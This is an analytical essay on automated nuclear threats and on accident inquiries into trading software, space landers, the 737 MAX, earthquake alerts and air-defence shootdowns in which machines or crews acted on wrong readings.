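Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes threats more convincing. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. Everyone read a vague warning, then an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO crossed that line. In one version of the threat, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO's intervention. Participants estimated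 the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon and said whether they would support crossing the line.

The first study had 800 members of the public, each of whom read one of the two explicit threats. The second had about 1,060, and removed the sentence in each threat that said whether a computer or Putin would make the final decision. The third had 117 members of Parliament (MPs), who read both threats in random order. The table shows how the automated threat changed answers compared with the human-controlled one.

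| | First public study | Second public study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | Up 0.6 points, not statistically significant |
| Support for crossing the line | Down | Down, not statistically significant | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of accidental use | Up more than 13 points | Up | Up 1.6 points, not statistically significant |

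Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first study, an explicit threat of either kind raised the share of people who thought Russian nuclear use was likely to 56%, from 35% after the vague warning. Explicit threats also made the MPs less willing to cross the line. But they had a drawback for Russia, because they increased British public support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automating the threat did not significantly add to these changes in public opinion.

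The MPs' answers are puzzling because they found the automated threat no more believable but were more willing to give in to it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The study did not test either explanation. Nine points among 117 people is only about ten or eleven MPs, so the result should be repeated before anyone bases policy on it.

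Fear of accidents could make an automated threat more effective, as in Schelling's example of the climbers, but the same fear should deter a leader from building the system. The public thought accidents were more likely with automation, but the MPs did not. The researchers suggest this may be because politicians trust governments to test such systems properly. On average, the MPs put the chance of accidental use at more than a quarter both with and without automation.

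The experiments concern a threat to use nuclear weapons first, to protect a conquest, so they provide little evidence on whether a retaliatory system like Perimeter deters an attack. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and that the automatic system was on. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the effects modest and admit that a real state would struggle to prove it had automated anything, because it would not show an enemy its source code and would have a reason to bluff.

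A bluff about automatic launch might still work. In 2025 Russia's former president Dmitry Medvedev invoked the Dead Hand in an online dispute with Donald Trump, who said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response. Medvedev did not have to show that Perimeter launches automatically. Specialists outside Russia still disagree about whether it can, more than forty years after it went on duty.

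## Accident inquiries into machines that trusted a wrong reading

Outsiders cannot inspect the rules that Perimeter's computers follow, but investigators have examined many civilian machines that acted on a wrong reading. In most of the best-documented cases, the system also had a correct signal that did not affect what the machine did.

### Orders that never registered as filled

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a program kept trading for about 45 minutes after filling customers' orders. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, investigated. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to this program, called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them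 to exchanges.

SMARS had once used a function called Power Peg, which kept a running count of the shares traded and stopped sending orders once the total matched what the customer had asked for. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the company moved the counter to an earlier point in the program without retesting Power Peg. The function could no longer detect when an order was full, but nobody noticed because it was not in use.

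In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had formerly switched on an old function called Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and no second technician checked the work. When trading opened on 1 August, flagged orders that reached the eighth server started Power Peg.

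Power Peg processed 212 customer orders and produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and in the other 74 it had sold about $3.15 billion more in shares than it owned.

Several signals could have exposed the error.

| Signal | Why it did not stop the trading |
|---|---|
| 97 automatic e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", sent between about 8:01 and the 9:30 opening | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |
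| Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were full | The information never reached SMARS |
| An account with a $2 million limit began filling with unexplained trades | The limit was not connected to anything that could block orders |
| Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen | The screen did not show the limits, lagged in heavy trading and could not stop orders |

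SMARS received no information about what its commands had done, although the missing connection was only between two parts of one company's software. The SEC suggested comparing the orders that entered SMARS with the orders that left it, which would have shown 212 coming in and several million going out.

Knight's staff had about 45 minutes to respond, longer than the flight of an intercontinental missile, and they made the problem worse. While SMARS kept trading, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, presumably because they suspected the most recent change. This started Power Peg on those servers too. The staff had no written guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

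Market prices were a poor check on the fault because Knight's faulty trades were helping to move them. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

Knight had received a warning of sorts the previous October, when one trading desk kept using data from a weekend disaster-recovery test to quote prices on Monday morning. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Both the error and the response closely resemble those at NORAD in November 1979, when exercise data appeared on its screens. Knight fixed the system that had failed without asking whether other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC's findings come from a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied them, so no court has tested them.

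### A correct altitude and an impossible one

The Japanese company ispace lost a lunar lander on 26 April 2023 because its software rejected a correct reading. According to ispace (2023), the craft began its descent from about 100 kilometres. When it crossed the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 kilometres high, the measured altitude rose sharply. The gap between this measurement and the software's own estimate was larger than the designers had expected, so the software classed the sensor as faulty and ignored it from then on.

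The lander then completed its landing sequence about 5 kilometres above the ground. It slowed to less than 1 metre per second, in a vertical position, and its estimated altitude reached zero. It kept descending slowly until the fuel ran out, and then fell. At 1 metre per second, it would have needed 83 minutes to reach the ground. A fall from 5 kilometres in lunar gravity takes about 80 seconds and ends at roughly 125 metres per second.

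The altimeter could have corrected the altitude estimate throughout. The error was also detectable without an extra sensor, because a lander at zero altitude should be touching the ground and this one was still descending. Software that rechecked the altimeter when it detected this contradiction might have saved the lander, if enough fuel remained.

The rejection filter was a sensible way to keep the descent stable if the altimeter broke. But ispace chose a new landing site after finishing its critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain along the new route. The cliff accounts for about 3 kilometres of the error, but the published summary of the company's investigation into its own failure does not explain the other 2.

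Schiaparelli, a European Space Agency (ESA) test lander, crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016 after its software accepted a correct radar reading and combined it with a false estimate of which way up the craft was. The timeline comes from the inquiry report, ESA's *ExoMars 2016* (2017).

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The parachute deploys, and the craft soon swings faster than its rotation sensor can measure |
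| 14:46:19 | The radar switches on and returns correct distances |
| 14:46:46 | After more than five seconds of disagreement between the radar and the software's estimate, the software uses the radar anyway |
| 14:46:49 | The craft releases its parachute and back cover |
| 14:46:51 | The thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stop at an altitude of about 3.7 kilometres |
| 14:47:28 | The craft hits the ground at about 150 metres per second |

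The trouble began when the lander swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure, and the sensor raised a flag to mark the reading as saturated. While the flag was up, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate, when it was swinging back and forth. This false rotation added up to about 165 degrees, so the software calculated that the lander was hanging almost upside down.

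The wrong tilt estimate did no harm until the radar came on. The radar measured distance along its beam, and the software multiplied that distance by the cosine of the craft's estimated tilt to get the altitude. The estimated tilt was 165 degrees, which has a cosine of −0.97, so a distance of 4 kilometres became an altitude of minus 3.9 kilometres. The program did not check for negative altitudes.

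The craft then followed rules that were reasonable for a true altitude. It was programmed to release the parachute below a certain height, so the reading of minus 3.9 kilometres triggered the release. It was also programmed to stop the thrusters when its energy fell below a limit. Its energy per kilogram is *gh* + *v*²/2, where *g* is Martian gravity (3.7 metres per second squared), *h* is the altitude and *v* is the speed. At a speed of, say, 80 metres per second, the second term is 3,200 joules, but the false altitude makes the first about −14,400. The thrusters therefore shut down as soon as the program allowed, after firing for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017). The computer then switched on the instruments meant for the ground.

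Schiaparelli's software correctly detected that its sources of information disagreed, but its designers had planned only for faults in the radar, not for an error in the estimated tilt. Because the craft could not land without the radar, they had the software use it after a few seconds whatever the comparison showed. The radar could have exposed the error in the estimated tilt, because a lander that was really upside down would not have received echoes from the surface.

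ispace's software favoured its estimate over the sensor, and Schiaparelli's forced the sensor in without doubting the estimate. Both rules settled in advance which source was at fault. ESA recommended checks that do not depend on knowing this: an altitude cannot be negative, for example, and cannot drop from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in one second. The inquiry board believed that the lander could potentially have touched down safely even after the tilt error, using information it already had on board.

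The immediate cause was a wrong figure for how long the saturation flag lasted. The project team believed it was 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured it when the supplier delivered the sensor. Had the flag been that short, the landing would probably have succeeded and nobody would have noticed the missing checks. Human confirmation could not have helped, because the descent took six minutes and a radio signal took nearly ten to reach Earth.

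### Altimeters that failed on the Moon in 2025

Better rules for choosing between an estimate and a sensor help little when the sensor returns nothing usable. Resilience, ispace's second lander, crashed on 6 June 2025 because its laser rangefinder produced valid measurements too late for the craft to slow down. Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* reports that contact ended 193 metres above the surface, with the lander moving at 42 metres per second, which put it less than five seconds from the ground.

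Although the two crashes look alike, ispace (2025) concluded that the landing software was not to blame for the second. It found no sign that anyone had installed the rangefinder at the wrong angle or that the craft had tilted during descent. The remaining explanations were that the sensor had deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected. *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (SpacePolicyOnline, 2025) reports that the company had not established exactly what failed and was still considering four possible factors.

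ispace's *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026) summarises seven recommendations from a later review. One is terrain-relative navigation, in which a lander works out its position by matching what it observes below against a map. This would give the craft a source of position that does not depend on the laser. Other recommendations include more testing and better fault detection. The task force included specialists from NASA, ESA and the Japanese space agency, but ispace commissioned it, and five of its twelve listed members were ispace staff or directors.

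Three months before Resilience, the American lander Athena came to rest on its side near the Moon's south pole. Its owner, Intuitive Machines, reviewed the landing with outside experts. Spaceflight Now's *Intuitive Machines’ CEO points to issues that prevented upright touchdown* (2025) lists interference with the laser altimeter first among the causes, along with difficult terrain and lighting. *Here's why the private Athena lunar lander toppled over on the moon* quotes the chief executive, Steve Altemus, describing "signal noise and distortion" in the last phase of the descent. He also blamed long shadows and dim light, which suggests that the lander's second way of finding its position was impaired at the same time as the altimeter.

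The company's previous lander had tipped over in February 2024, also after a problem with its laser altimeter, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *IM-2’s Imperfect Landing Due to Altimeter Interference, South Pole Lighting Conditions*. These explanations are weaker evidence than the Schiaparelli report because Altemus gave his on a call with investors, and a company has commercial reasons to present a failure as understood and fixable.

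### Protection against a fault that had not happened

A false alert can also do damage by triggering measures meant to protect the machine. Lunar Trailblazer, a small NASA orbiter designed to map water on the Moon, launched on 26 February 2025 and went silent the next day. NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) lists four times the spacecraft responded to an excessive voltage that did not exist. The threshold for the response was too low. A power specialist had calculated and recorded the correct value before launch, but nobody entered it in the software.

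The spacecraft could have survived the false alerts alone. But a bug kept the response to them from stopping another set of commands, and the two sets conflicted and made the computer restart. The spacecraft also had a safe mode that was supposed to turn its solar panels toward the sun when something went wrong, but a sign error made it turn them away. The protective systems therefore helped cause the kind of power problem that the alerts had falsely reported, and the craft ended up cold, short of power and unable to control its orientation.

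People on the ground received correct information. According to NASA's sequence of events, the sign error was discovered before the second of the four false voltage alerts. The review board thought the team could have recovered from any one of the faults, given enough time, but that the combination was too much.

A full test of the panels with the final flight software should have caught the sign error, but the project never ran one. During a simpler test, someone noticed that the panels rotated in opposite directions. The team closed the query with a note that the software accounted for this, but nobody checked that claim against the spacecraft.

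### The Boeing 737 MAX

In two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to stop it. Boeing had designed MCAS to do this if the aircraft appeared to be climbing too steeply into the oncoming air. The program relied on a vane on the side of the fuselage that measures the angle of the airflow. Each aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS read only one on any flight.

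Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that the left angle-of-attack vane, which a repair shop had miscalibrated, read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, an automatic flight-control program, treated the reading as a dangerous nose-up angle and moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to lower the nose. The captain raised the nose again with a switch on his control column, which interrupted MCAS. Five seconds after he released the switch, the program started again because it was still using the reading from the same vane.

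MCAS moved the stabiliser and the pilot corrected it more than twenty times. MCAS had no record that it had already acted on this reading, and it did not count the pilot's repeated corrections as evidence that the vane was wrong. The pilot could correct a single movement of up to 2.5 degrees, but repeated movements were dangerous because each new command started from wherever the last correction had left the stabiliser. When the captain handed control to the first officer, the corrections became too short to offset the MCAS commands, and the aircraft dived.

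The right-hand vane gave the correct reading throughout. The evening before, another crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, had met the same fault in the same aircraft. They reached Jakarta safely because they cut the electric power to the stabiliser. Their maintenance report left out that step, so the next crew did not learn of it.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Soon after take-off, the reading from its left angle-of-attack vane jumped to about 75 degrees, an angle that an airliner in controlled flight could not plausibly reach, while the right one read about 15. Boeing had already told airlines to cut power to the stabiliser in such cases, and the crew did so, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. The power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft did not recover. Ethiopian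 investigators blamed an electrical fault for the vane's reading, while their American and French counterparts thought it more likely that something, probably a bird, had struck the vane.

Boeing assumed in its safety case that pilots would recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and correct it within a few seconds. But the faulty vane also fed the stall warning and the corrections to the airspeed and altitude displays, so a single fault gave pilots a shaking control column and several other warnings at once. The warnings seemed to confirm each other, and none identified MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the flight manual.

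The redesign that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved in November 2020 made three changes to MCAS. The software now compares the two vanes and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS acts only once for each steep climb, and pilots can always overcome its stabiliser movements with the control column alone. European regulators also got Boeing to commit to a third source for the angle, calculated from other instruments.

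Comparing two vanes can show that they disagree but not which one is faulty, so the new software turns MCAS off when they disagree. This is acceptable because the aircraft flies safely without MCAS. Schiaparelli had no such fallback because it could not land without its radar. A state that fears losing its missiles or its leaders may feel that it has no fallback either, because doing nothing is what its planners most want to avoid.

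### Earthquake alerts that stop trains

Japan's high-speed railways let a machine act on an alert before anyone can confirm it, and few people object. An earthquake sends out a fast, weak wave followed by slower, more destructive ones. Seismometers near the source detect the first wave and send a signal that reaches the railway before the slower waves do. The railway's equipment then cuts power to the line, and the trains brake automatically.

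An earthquake's destructive waves travel at about 3.5 kilometres a second, so they reach a train 100 kilometres from the source after about 29 seconds. If detection takes 9 seconds, the train has 20 seconds to brake. A train travelling at 300 kilometres an hour that loses 3 kilometres an hour each second will have slowed to 240 when the shaking starts, with about a third less energy to do damage. If a person took 10 seconds to confirm the alert first, the train would lose only half as much speed before the shaking.

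On 11 March 2011, a coastal seismometer triggered the brakes on high-speed trains north of Tokyo before an earthquake's strongest shaking reached the line, and no train carrying passengers derailed. Automatic braking works less well near an earthquake's source, where the weak early waves and the strong later ones arrive almost together. High-speed trains derailed in earthquakes in 2004 and 2022, but no one on board was killed.

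The alerts are often inaccurate. The Japan Meteorological Agency, which runs the separate public warning system, counts a forecast as correct if it comes within one step of the measured shaking on the Japanese intensity scale. About three-quarters of forecasts met that standard in the year to March 2010. In the following year, which included the great earthquake of March 2011, fewer than a third did. Many aftershocks occurred at once, and the software combined separate small earthquakes into large ones that did not exist.

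Japan's earthquake early warning system has sometimes been badly wrong. In August 2013, noise from a seabed sensor coincided with a magnitude 2.3 earthquake, and the system calculated a magnitude of 7.8 and warned much of central and western Japan. In January 2018, it treated two small earthquakes on opposite sides of the country as one. In July 2020, it placed a distant earthquake too close to the mainland and warned the Tokyo region of strong shaking that did not occur. A power surge at one station in August 2016 produced an estimate of magnitude 9.1 under Tokyo Bay. That estimate went only to specialised users, but some trains stopped.

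The United States had a similar failure on 4 December 2025. At 8:06 a.m. ShakeAlert, the warning system of the US Geological Survey (USGS), reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, although no earthquake had occurred. People in the San Francisco Bay Area, about 180 miles away, received phone alerts to drop and take cover. A USGS geophysicist said in a Reuters report carried by Aletihad that, to his knowledge, the system had never issued a false alert like it.

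USGS (2026) attributed the false alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada to a combination of issues involving data from five seismometers, so having several sensors evidently did not prevent the error. Accounts differ on how quickly the agency corrected it. Fang (2025), in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*, reports a cancellation several minutes later, while FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* says the correction took roughly an hour. They could both be right if they refer to different steps, since FOX Weather also reports that the event disappeared from the agency's listings within moments.

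Automatic braking is defensible here because a needless stop does little harm and is easy to undo. If it does a ten-thousandth of the harm that braking prevents in a real earthquake, stopping is the better choice whenever the chance of an earthquake exceeds about 0.01%. The error also becomes clear quickly. Strong shaking from Carson City would have taken about a minute and a half to reach San Francisco, and once that time passes without any, the trains can start again.

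Another advantage of braking is that its effect does not build up. A stopped train cannot stop any further, however many false alerts follow. A single Knight order or a single movement of the 737's stabiliser also did little harm and could be reversed, but the machines caused damage by repeating these actions without checking the result. A designer therefore has to ask what would happen if the machine performed an action a thousand times, and set a limit if the result would be unacceptable.

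Readying missiles can lead an adversary to ready its own, so a readiness order is riskier than its direct effects suggest. Braking a train after an earthquake alert carries no similar risk, because it doesn't make an earthquake more likely.

Even minor false alarms do some harm. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025), lawmakers told the USGS that the Nevada alert had confused the public and emergency managers, and asked how the system decides when to send one. Phone alerts rely on people obeying them within seconds, so a series of false ones could make them useless. Train brakes, by contrast, work equally well after any number of false alarms, unless the railway disconnects them because of those alarms.

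### Why a crash report cannot give a failure rate

Inquiries are good at establishing how an accident happened because investigators can change one thing and rerun the events. Schiaparelli's software contained a second error, in the assumed direction of rotation, that seemed a plausible cause of the crash. Investigators could not have ruled it out just by reading the program. Tests after the flight showed that only the duration of the saturation flag mattered, because the tilt estimate would have been equally wrong with either direction of rotation.

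Accident inquiries can't show how often such systems fail, because no board investigates a successful landing. A filter like ispace's may have saved other spacecraft by rejecting readings that really were faulty. Knight's 97 unread e-mails look like an obvious warning in hindsight, but how unreasonable it was to ignore them depends on how many similar messages the firm's systems sent on mornings when nothing was wrong.

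For lunar landings, the number of attempts is known. Three craft tried in 2025, and one, Firefly Aerospace's Blue Ghost, landed upright and worked. Altimeters contributed to both failures. But three attempts by three different designs are too few to give a useful failure rate for any of them, let alone for a warning system that shares none of their parts.

Crashes were much easier to estimate for the 737 MAX, because the fault was known and hundreds of identical aircraft flew every day. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA calculated that without a fix to MCAS there might be about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. But this number depended mainly on a guess about what crews would do. According to the US House transportation committee, which published the analysis, the FAA assumed that 99 crews out of 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds. If the true figure were 98,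 the estimate would double. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed less than five months after the Lion Air one, though its crew had received Boeing's instructions and followed at least the most important of them.

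## Shootdown inquiries where a person was in the chain

The pilots of the 737 MAX had to counteract a system that was already acting. Air defence crews are usually better placed, because a person can approve or block a shot before the missile leaves. The rule that a person must approve an action before the system carries it out is called human confirmation. Whether the person catches a false alert depends on what information they can get that the system cannot, and on how long they have to get it.

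### A Tornado that matched the profile of a missile

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its computer classifies each object by how it flies, and in automatic mode it also fires unless the crew stop it. In a 2017 paper for the think tank CNAS, the psychologist John Hawley, who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, described it as one of the first US tactical systems able to use lethal force with minimal human oversight.

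On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base and killed both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence summary of the inquiry, the symbol on the battery's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the Patriot crew. The Patriot crew sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code. They got no answer and fired. They had about a minute to decide, and they followed their rules of engagement.

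FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power, although it seemed to its crew to be working. IFF was the operators' one separate check, and an aircraft with failed IFF gave the same result as an enemy missile. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way to the Gulf, so the operators could not compare their screen with the wider picture of the airspace. They therefore had almost no information beyond what the computer had.

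The British board of inquiry found the computer's criteria much too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and a jet descending to land could match them. The board also thought that if the battery's crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the crew had been trained to engage early and trust the system. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists eight contributory factors, including the aircraft's routing and the battery's IFF procedures.

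Bayes' rule shows how much the broad criteria mattered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is one missile for every 4,000 friendly flights, missiles never answer an IFF query, and faults keep 5% of friendly flights from answering. Silence then raises the odds of a missile from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 200. If every missile and 1% of friendly flights match the computer's criteria, a silent track that matches has a 33% chance of being a missile. If only 0.1% of friendly flights matched, the chance would be 83%.

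Whether 33% is enough to justify firing depends on the type of missile suspected. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) compare thousands of possible deaths from a missed ballistic missile with fewer than ten from shooting down a friendly aircraft. If the first mistake would kill a thousand people and the second ten, firing makes sense at a probability of only about 1%. An anti-radiation missile threatens mainly the battery itself, so the two mistakes might kill similar numbers of people, and the threshold would be nearer 50%. A crew trained to fire early at ballistic missiles would therefore be too quick to fire at a suspected anti-radiation missile.

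### Patriot's second victim and the question of trust

Ten days later a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Nathan White. In the usual account, a battalion officer thought a ballistic missile was approaching and ordered the battery to make its launchers ready. By that account, the system was in automatic mode and fired once they were ready, although nobody had decided to fire. Accounts differ on whether the false missile track came from White's own aircraft or from interference between radars.

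A third encounter destroyed no aircraft. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response. The pilot's reading correctly showed that a radar was tracking the aircraft, but the pilot could not tell from it that the operators were on the same side.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, examined Patriot's performance in the war. According to SpaceNews's account of the published summary, the board judged that the batteries had too much autonomy, that this had probably contributed to the losses, and that operators should have done more to choose targets. It also criticised the identification equipment and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with that of other sensors. Operators had learned to trust the software, an approach better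 suited to a heavy missile attack than to skies full of friendly aircraft.

The MIT slides give flight times of three to four minutes for one Iraqi missile and six to seven for another, which leaves little time for discussion. The board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, with nine apparent intercepts, but the two friendly aircraft made up 18% of Patriot's engagements, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. That rate led the general in charge of air defence training to ask for a separate study of human performance.

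A person decided to fire on the Tornado, so giving operators more control would not have saved it by itself. Combining sensors, which the board discussed, would have helped more because it would have given the operators something to compare with the computer's classification.

### An airliner climbing on the tapes and descending in the reports

Unlike the Patriot systems, whose errors the crews followed, the Aegis system on the cruiser USS Vincennes had correct data. On 3 July 1988 the ship shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis, which tracks objects and directs weapons, had recorded the airliner climbing. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that the crew concluded a fighter was descending towards them, and that Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles when the aircraft was 9 miles away.

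Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, according to an endorsement of the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). He was fighting Iranian gunboats at the same time. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings, most of which the ship had sent on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. Some of the ship's crew reported an identification code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The ship's recorders captured only a civilian code from the airliner, as Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* recounts.

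Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought that stress and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part. On this reading, people misinterpreted correct numbers as signs of an attack because they expected one.

The crew were the main source of the error, but the Aegis computer system made one of their mistakes very easy to make. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that Aegis first tracked the airliner as number 4474, then switched it to 4131, the number another American ship was using for it. Aegis reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet elsewhere over the Gulf. When Rogers asked about 4474, his crew replied that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet. The reassignment accounts well for that reply, but it doesn't explain why the crew had already identified the airliner as an F-14.

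The other ship was the frigate USS Sides, whose captain, David Carlson, had less advanced equipment. He noted that the aircraft was climbing steadily and not emitting an F-14's radar signals, and he correctly judged it to be an airliner. But he could not see the Vincennes's Aegis display and assumed it gave a better picture than his own, so he kept his assessment to himself.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially repeated the crew's mistaken account in public, announcing that the aircraft had been diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasts this with Fogarty's findings that it was climbing at 10,000 feet, inside the corridor. Without the data tapes, investigators would have had little evidence beyond the crew's sincere but mistaken testimony,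 which is a reason to be cautious about incidents known mainly from memory, including the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

Officials afterwards promised to change the displays and to give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Changing the displays was sensible because the ship's large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work it out from changing numbers during a battle.

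### Flight 752 and the unanswered call

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian missile unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American bases in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its air defence crews were expecting a counter-strike.

Iranian investigators traced the error to the unit's recent move. Their *Factual Report* of July 2020 found that the crew had not realigned the system with north, so every object appeared 107 degrees away from its true direction (105 in their final report). An airliner climbing away from the capital's main airport therefore seemed to come from a different direction.

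Within 30 seconds of detecting the aircraft, the operator tried to report it to a coordination centre. The message did not get through, but he fired anyway. OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752* quotes the rule from the Iranian findings that operators who cannot reach the centre and have no order "are not authorised to fire". According to The National's *Iran says misaligned radar led to Ukrainian jet downing*, the unit fired twice without approval.

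The procedure rightly treated a lost connection as a reason to hold fire, but the operator took the silence to mean that the decision was his. A launcher that physically could not fire without a code from the centre would have saved the airliner. Commanders dislike such locks because they would make the launcher useless in a real attack that cut the connection.

Canadian government investigators doubted that one operator's mistakes could explain the shootdown. In *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, they argued that such a large alignment error should have been obvious to his immediate commanders. It would have shifted every target by the same angle, including the flights that left the airport earlier that morning, and the unit had very likely discussed some of those flights with its command. Iran replied that the system had been on standby for more than an hour after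 the unit moved. The investigators found this hard to believe because Iran's forces were on high alert.

The chapter *Command and Control Failures* notes that an Iranian centre coordinating civilian and military flights had the airliner's radar data and flight details. Iran has not shown whether anyone passed these to the missile unit or its commanders. If nobody did, the operator lacked the information that would have identified the aircraft, and he might not have got it even if he had been able to reach his command.

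### The Gettysburg and the jets it was protecting

On 22 December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two F/A-18s from their own carrier group for cruise missiles and fired at them in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had attacked the ships with missiles and drones that night. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile struck. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

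The ship had several ways of recognising a friendly aircraft, and most of them were working badly. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* draws on the Navy's investigation, published in December 2025:

- The IFF equipment had failed repeatedly, and the people on watch did not know it was faulty.
- Link 16, a radio network that shares the positions of friendly forces, had been dropping out for weeks.
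- The ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shots so that a helicopter could land.
- The radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar.

No single fault explains all of these, but people had noticed the most important faults, and that knowledge did not reach the operators. The Washington Times (2025) reports that operators who came on at a shift change did not know about the IFF fault. The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. As in the Tornado case, a jet that gave no valid IFF reply looked like a threat. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an unofficial commentary, adds that the ship's missile system will not fire at an aircraft that replies correctly. If so, the last automatic safeguard depended on the equipment that was failing.

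According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit during the minute or so in which the Gettysburg fired both missiles. The carrier group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The ship also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

Investigators mostly blamed the Gettysburg's captain. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) quotes their finding that his decision to shoot was "neither reasonable nor prudent", a judgment they based on all the information available to him. They also found that the crew relied too much on the ship's technology. The public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists poor joint training, weak backup from the crew and lack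 of cohesion, but leaves out the equipment. That omission is hard to defend, because a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and the service has spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown. The investigators did count the faulty IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances, but they concluded that the captain had been able to understand and mitigate the problem.

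### Friendly fire in 2026

Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived (Ryan, *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*). US Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences and opened an investigation. In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that the Congressional Research Service also counted the jets as friendly-fire losses.

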